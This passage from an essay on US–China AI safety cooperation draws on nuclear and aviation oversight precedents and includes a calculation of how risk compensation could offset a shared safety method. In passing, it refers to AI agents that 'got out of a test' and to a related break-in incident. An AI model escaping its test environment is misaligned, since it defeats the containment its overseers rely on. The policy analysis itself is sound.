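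- Critics say inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium. The reply is that training a leading model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can find.
- Critics say the IAEA itself has failed.

The second reply is good for training but weaker afterwards, because an inspector could find a data centre but nobody could find every copy of an open model. The IAEA's history answers the third objection. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, but because an inspectorate already existed, governments could improve it, and they drew up an agreement that gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted it. The proposal's main difficulty is that the United States and China would both have to let inspectors into their most valuable data centres. The nuclear-armed states never gave the IAEA such rights over their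 own weapons plants, so the treaty is a poor precedent for inspecting the two leaders in a race.

### The objection that sharing leaks capability

RAND makes the strongest case against sharing safety methods with China. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more useful as well as better behaved, and a government can use the same method to make it repeat propaganda. A test of hacking skill can be used to train a model to hack. Research on how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips.

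RAND adds that even a method that only improved safety could backfire. A military that trusted its AI more might use it in more dangerous places, just as better seatbelts and brakes might encourage people to drive faster.

A rough calculation shows how large this second effect would have to be. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Suppose this means that the chance of an accident in each risky use falls by a quarter, and that danger also rises in step with capability:

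- the new risk per use is 0.75 × 1.02 = 0.765 of the old one
- total risk returns to its old level if the number of risky uses grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.765, or about 1.31

If the rival responded to the safety method by increasing its risky uses of AI by 31 per cent, the world would be no safer. Use of AI is already growing much faster than that, but only the growth caused by the safety method would offset its benefit. The method might cause very little of the growth in customer-service chatbots, but it could cause all of the growth in use of a weapon that commanders had refused to deploy until it became reliable.

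The objection is therefore persuasive for only some methods. RAND suggests starting with risk management and incident reporting, where there is little to leak and China has practical experience. It concedes that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most technical secrets themselves, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter. That reasoning would not justify keeping quiet about an accident, because a company that tells a rival how its agents got out of a test may be embarrassed but gives away very little.

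### Whether it takes a disaster

Judging by the nuclear industry, companies seem to accept peer review only after a disaster. The industry created INPO after Three Mile Island and WANO after Chernobyl, and WANO extended its reviews only after Fukushima.

Cooperation on safety has begun elsewhere without a disaster like Chernobyl to prompt it. Governments planned ICAO, the international aviation agency, because aircraft crossed borders, and airlines adopted a shared audit largely to avoid inspecting one another separately. The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks on its nuclear weapons although no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident. In each case the parties expected an early practical benefit.

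In the United States, a serious scare seems to have been enough to make AI companies accept more outside review. METR's joint review of four companies began five months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the embedded evaluators followed within four months after it, so the break-in probably sped up a change that had already begun. These arrangements are new, however, and a company that can choose its evaluators can later decide to do without them.

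Commercial pressure might bring Chinese companies into peer review sooner than diplomacy would. Chinese airlines agreed to the international audit when they wanted foreign partners, and Chinese AI companies want foreign users. A start-up that downloads Kimi has no power over its developer, Moonshot, but large customers abroad could refuse to use open models whose developers had not passed an independent review. The reviewers need not be American. British government testers have already examined Kimi K3, and the American and Chinese governments might find it easier to approve a visit to a third country. Moonshot would benefit most if its foreign rivals had to pass the same review.

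A disaster could also push the countries further apart. Chernobyl led to exchange visits partly because the Soviet Union was already opening up, whereas China is now tightening its travel controls. If a Chinese model caused a catastrophe in the United States, American politicians would be more likely to ban Chinese models than to send engineers to Hangzhou. Engineers who already knew one another could at least find out quickly what had happened, as Milton Levenson did through his contacts after Chernobyl.
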